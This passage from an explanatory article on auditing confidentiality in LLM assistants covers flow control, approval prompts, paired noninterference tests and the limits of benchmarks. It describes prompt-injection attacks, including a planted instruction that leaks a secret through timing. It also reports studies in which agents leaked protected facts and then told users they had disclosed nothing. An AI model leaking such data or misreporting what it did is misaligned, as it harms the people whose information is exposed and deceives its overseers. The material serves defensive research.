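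For a reply to Marco, a more useful prompt would show Alex the exact text and state that it draws on Priya's email, that Marco isn't allowed to read that email, and that Marco has already received two messages based on it. The last fact would help Alex notice leaks that build up over time. Software should take these facts from its own records instead of asking the model for a summary, because planted text could influence the summary. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers may try to manipulate what a prompt shows and leave the design of safer prompts to future work.

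The records can also be wrong or incomplete. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to supply their display. In a separate test, it caught 89 per cent of the violations, but when some of the records were missing, it caught only 64 per cent of those that built up over several steps. If the monitor misses a connection, the approval prompt looks harmless, and a reviewer who trusts the display may be worse off than one who reads the log.

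### Does flow control only move the judgment?

The sceptic is right about Marco's question. A label can show that Priya has not permitted Marco to read her figures, but nobody can tell from it whether she would mind him knowing that sales rose. Flow control also requires somebody to decide who owns each piece of data and which calls need approval.

However, without flow control, the model makes the same judgment and nobody sees it. The agents in *AgentCIScope* disclosed protected facts during ordinary office work without asking anyone. Sending such a message to Alex for approval moves the judgment from a model that may not have noticed the problem to a person who can be told what it is. The company can also find the approval if Priya later asks who allowed the disclosure.

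The number of judgments can also fall sharply. Three of the four requests about Alex's inbox need no release, and so no approval, when separate model calls handle them. But Yan's results suggest that an operator can't rely on people to review the remaining prompts well just because there are fewer of them.

An operator can ask for approval less often and refuse some calls outright. Hossain and colleagues had their monitor block any call that it classified as a violation or couldn't assess. With one of the two agents they tested, this reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with attacks, with no person involved. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104. When records were missing, harmless completions fell further, to 77 per cent. They suggest sending a person the cases the monitor can't assess, along with a statement of what is missing.

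For unpublished sales figures, the operator could block any message that needs Priya's permission and doesn't have it, whatever Alex clicks. Priya could decide before the quarter ends whether colleagues may learn if sales rose. Her decision couldn't then depend on the result, so nobody could infer the result from it, and the assistant could answer Marco without an approval prompt. Yan's participants mostly avoided committing themselves in advance, but their categories were as broad as sending or publishing any information. Priya might find it easier to commit to a rule about one fact.

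## Testing whether a release rule holds

Suppose Priya agrees, before the quarter ends, that Marco may learn whether sales rose but nothing else about her figures. The operator builds this rule into the assistant using the narrow function described earlier. An auditor must then check whether the finished assistant follows the rule.

### Why one run is not enough

Suppose the auditor reads this reply to Marco: "Yes, sales rose. Alex will call you next week." It looks harmless, but if the assistant offers a call only when growth exceeds 5 per cent, the offer reveals more than Marco is allowed to know. The auditor can discover this only by comparing the reply with one from a run in which growth was lower.

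Computer scientists call noninterference a hyperproperty because it constrains a system's whole set of runs. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) note in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* that two runs are enough to disprove such a property if the system is deterministic. Assistants usually sample their words at random, so the auditor has to compare how often each result occurs.

### The paired test

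1. Fix everything except the secret: Alex's request, Marco's email, the stranger's email, the calendar and the version of the model.
2. Choose two secrets for which the rule permits the same answer, such as growth of 8 per cent and growth of 3 per cent.
3. Run the assistant many times with each secret, in random order, and restore its memory and files before every run.
4. Record everything that each observer can see.
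5. Compare how often each result occurs with the two secrets.

This tests delimited release experimentally. Comparing growth of 8 per cent with a fall of 8 per cent would not show whether the rule holds, because the rule lets Marco tell them apart. That pair can still be used to check the test itself, which should detect the difference.

The auditor has to record more than the wording of the reply. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng et al., 2026) lists six signals that a website can observe: whether a request arrives, which page it asks for, and the number, order, timing and size of requests. The auditor should also record which tools the assistant called, whether the run stopped early, and any refusals, because a refusal can reveal confidential information. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a model repeats a list of strings but omits one because it overlaps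 with confidential information, so the reader can tell which string is sensitive.

Timing can reveal a secret even when the messages are identical. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which a user approves the exact text of one reply, but a planted instruction makes the agent try to send a private value first. If the value differs from the approved text, a monitor blocks it and the planned reply goes out on time. If the value matches, the monitor lets it through, and the attacker learns of the match because the approved text arrives one step early.

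#### Differences that the secret did not cause

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in a protected value. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two runs in each pair apart from features such as the number of tool calls. After five turns, the classifier was right 56.6 per cent of the time, which is above chance. But they had always generated the same member of the pair first, so they could not separate the effect of the secret from that of the order. They concluded that the result did not establish a leak, and that a test would need a random order or repeated runs to do so.

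Details of the software can have the same effect. Bounite and Iklassov changed only the seed Python uses to hash text. This altered the order in which an agent saw its tools, which changed up to 17 per cent of its results on Agent Security Bench, a test of resistance to planted instructions. An auditor should fix such settings or draw them at random for every run, and should also compare runs that use the same secret to see how much the results vary when the secret doesn't change.

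Pairing runs that have different secrets and counting disagreements can miss a leak. Suppose the assistant offers a call 50 per cent of the time with one secret and 60 per cent of the time with the other. A run with the first secret and a run with the second will disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Two runs with the first secret also disagree half the time, so the leak shows only in how often the assistant offers a call with each secret.

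### How many runs the test needs

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference the auditor wants to detect. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the frequencies of some result, such as an offer to call, with the two secrets. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the usual approximation for the number of runs per secret is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

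50% against 55%:   7.84 · (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05²  ≈  1,560
```

The last column below shows how often Marco could tell which of two equally likely secrets was the real one after seeing this result once:

| Frequencies | Runs per secret | Marco guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 | 70% |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 55% |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 52.5% |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | 50.5% |

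Differences that take many runs to detect reveal little in a single message, but Marco can combine many messages about the same secret, so the auditor should account for this when choosing the smallest difference that matters. Testing many signals also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent signals and a 5 per cent risk for each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, so the auditor should confirm any finding on new runs.

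Some leaks are rare but easy to recognise, such as the growth figure appearing in a reply. If the auditor finds none in 300 independent runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* that would give such a clean result only one time in twenty:

```
(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%
```

At a leak rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. To bring the upper bound on that probability down to 5 per cent, the auditor would need about 17,500 runs without a leak.

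Repeating the same scenario gives less evidence than these formulas assume. APPA, the recovery system described earlier, let no attack succeed in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.23 per cent. But Kravchenko and colleagues point out that they reused 20 scenarios in one benchmark and 24 in the other. If every repetition of a scenario gave the same result, there would be only 44 independent trials, and the bound would be 6.6 per cent.

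### Paired tests on web agents

Software testers use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for two related inputs compare as they should when nobody knows the correct output for either. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for agents that compares the final state of the system instead of the wording. For confidentiality, that comparison can miss leaks in the wording, which Marco reads. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a check that replaces one source with neutral text during a run and uses a model to predict whether the agent would still make the same tool call. This can help locate the cause of a leak, but it depends on the accuracy of the model's prediction.

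*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's choices on one website reveal what it learned on another. In one task, the agent must look up the user's role in a trade union's member list and then register the user for a community event. The event's website offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without any organisation. The user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website.

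The benchmark has 20 types of secret and 100 tasks. For each task, the researchers changed the secret while keeping the second website the same, and ran each version three times. They shuffled the options in every session, kept the secret out of the web addresses and checked that every option completed the task. They also ran sessions in which the agent visited only the second website and so had no access to a secret. The result of each session was the choice recorded in the second website's log.

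The experiment covered 9,760 sessions with six models. In the 7,630 sessions where the agent held a secret, it chose the option matching that secret 61.1 per cent of the time. Agents holding a different secret chose the same option only 1.2 per cent of the time, so a general preference for certain options can't explain the result. Agents that knew a secret chose the neutral option in 31.2 per cent of sessions, compared with 87.2 per cent for agents that knew none. A difference this large would show up in a few runs per secret.

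The leak was much larger for some secrets than for others. Shahriar and colleagues measured how much more often agents with the secret made matching choices than agents without it. The difference averaged 83 percentage points for ten types of secret, including jobs and subscription levels, but was less than 3 points for the identity of the user's bank. It was 71 points when the first task required the agent to use the secret and 32 when other details were enough.

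The agents' own statements were poor evidence that they kept secrets. In 18.1 per cent of the sessions with a secret, the agent wrote in its memory that it would not share what it had learned, but it revealed the secret in 56.7 per cent of those sessions. In 34.5 per cent of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

The websites were simple and artificial, and the agents kept their full history, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Some of the choices were also defensible, since a doctor who asks for relevant resources may well prefer the collection for doctors. But that choice still reveals the user's occupation to the website, and a check on outgoing text would not detect it.

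### What a clean test leaves open

Comparing 8 and 3 per cent would miss an assistant that changes its behaviour only above 20 per cent. In the earlier example, 499 of the 1,000 growth figures are positive. Running each of those 1,560 times would take almost 780,000 runs and test only one email from Marco. So an auditor has to choose secrets that seem likely to cause trouble, such as extreme figures and values on either side of any threshold in the code or instructions. The auditor also needs to vary the rest of Priya's email, because it may contain other secrets.

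A leak can also appear later. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) gives the example of a hidden counter that doesn't affect ordinary outputs until a maintenance message reveals whether it is odd or even. So the test for Alex's assistant should continue into later sessions and include anything the assistant has stored in memory, logs or caches.

Attackers make the problem harder because they choose their text after studying the system. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports high leakage through an agent's tools under adversarial prompts, but finds that ordinary tasks do not cause it. Testing a thousand ordinary emails from Marco is therefore weak evidence about the one he might write if he wanted the figures. The auditor should ask someone who knows the design to look for such an email, then repeat the paired test with it. If that person doesn't find one, it may still exist.

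### What a proof leaves open

A proof can cover every secret and every text an attacker might write, but only within its assumptions. Dongol compares an agent with a reference version that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if planted instructions never let an attacker distinguish two secrets that no input would let them distinguish in the reference version. When the property fails, Dongol's method for disproving it produces two secrets, an attacker's input, and an observation that differs between the secrets. An auditor can use these to run a paired test.

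Dongol's definition needs no separate release rule because the plan serves as one. Like robust declassification, the definition doesn't cover whether the release itself is acceptable, so an assistant passes even if Alex's plan sends Marco all of Priya's email.

Proofs about agents also assume that the labels and tool descriptions are correct. Dongol's framework excludes tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. Kravchenko and colleagues note that if the mail server sends a message but the connection fails before it confirms this, APPA's log doesn't count the message as sent. A rule that allows only one message could then allow a second.

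Exceptions are also assumptions. A proof that Marco learns only whether sales rose doesn't establish that Priya agreed to tell him.

### What published scores measure

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo mostly report how often planted instructions succeed, which tests integrity. An assistant that ignores every planted instruction can still leak a secret, for example by writing more warmly to Marco after a good quarter. When Liang and colleagues tested FIDES and three other defences, none reduced a website's ability to infer users' questions from agents' choices by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. FIDES's guarantees do not cover implicit flows, but someone who saw only its perfect score against injections might expect them to.

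These scores can be misleading even as measures of integrity. In Bounite and Iklassov's tests, sorting the tools in alphabetical instead of reverse alphabetical order raised the success rate of attacks by up to 19 percentage points. When the server rejected every request in a run, the benchmark still counted the run as a failed attack, which gave a success rate of zero. An auditor should ask how many runs produced no result and how many ended without the agent doing anything.

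Privacy scores often depend on finding the secret in the output. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) compares several automated judges, three of which look for the secret's text by matching it exactly, normalising it first or reconstructing it from pieces. Such a judge would miss a case in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), where an assistant mentioned that someone took the antidepressant sertraline and the other party correctly inferred depression. That study instead measures how much the other party's belief changes.

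Many privacy benchmarks also examine only one message or the final output. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite an earlier benchmark, AgentLeak, in which checking only the final output missed 41.7 per cent of violations. Reading the entire run would catch those violations, but a benchmark score is evidence about implicit leaks only if the benchmark changes the secret and compares the results.

### An audit list for Alex's assistant

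The auditor should check the labels and exceptions before running paired tests, because the rule determines which answers the tests accept. If the rule wrongly permits a disclosure, the assistant can make that disclosure and still pass.

| What to check | What the design should specify | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | Marco and others on the thread, search companies, hosts of images and links, and readers of logs, caches and memory | The network log shows a request to a host that is not on the list |
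| Labels | Alex and Priya may read her preview; Alex and Marco may read his question | The readers on a label don't match the people on the original email |
| Exceptions | Marco may learn whether sales rose, as computed by ordinary code | What Marco sees differs between growth of 8 and 3 per cent |
| Who can trigger each exception | Alex's request starts the release, and text from Marco or the stranger cannot change which fact it reveals | Changing an outsider's email changes which record the code reads or which fact it releases |
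| Capacity | One yes-or-no answer per quarter across all sessions, with a reply sent in either case | The log shows a second answer for the same quarter, or replies go missing more often with one secret than with another |
| Who approves it | Priya, or the finance department if it owns the figures, before anyone knows the result | The approval is missing, comes only from Alex, or has a date after the figures were known |
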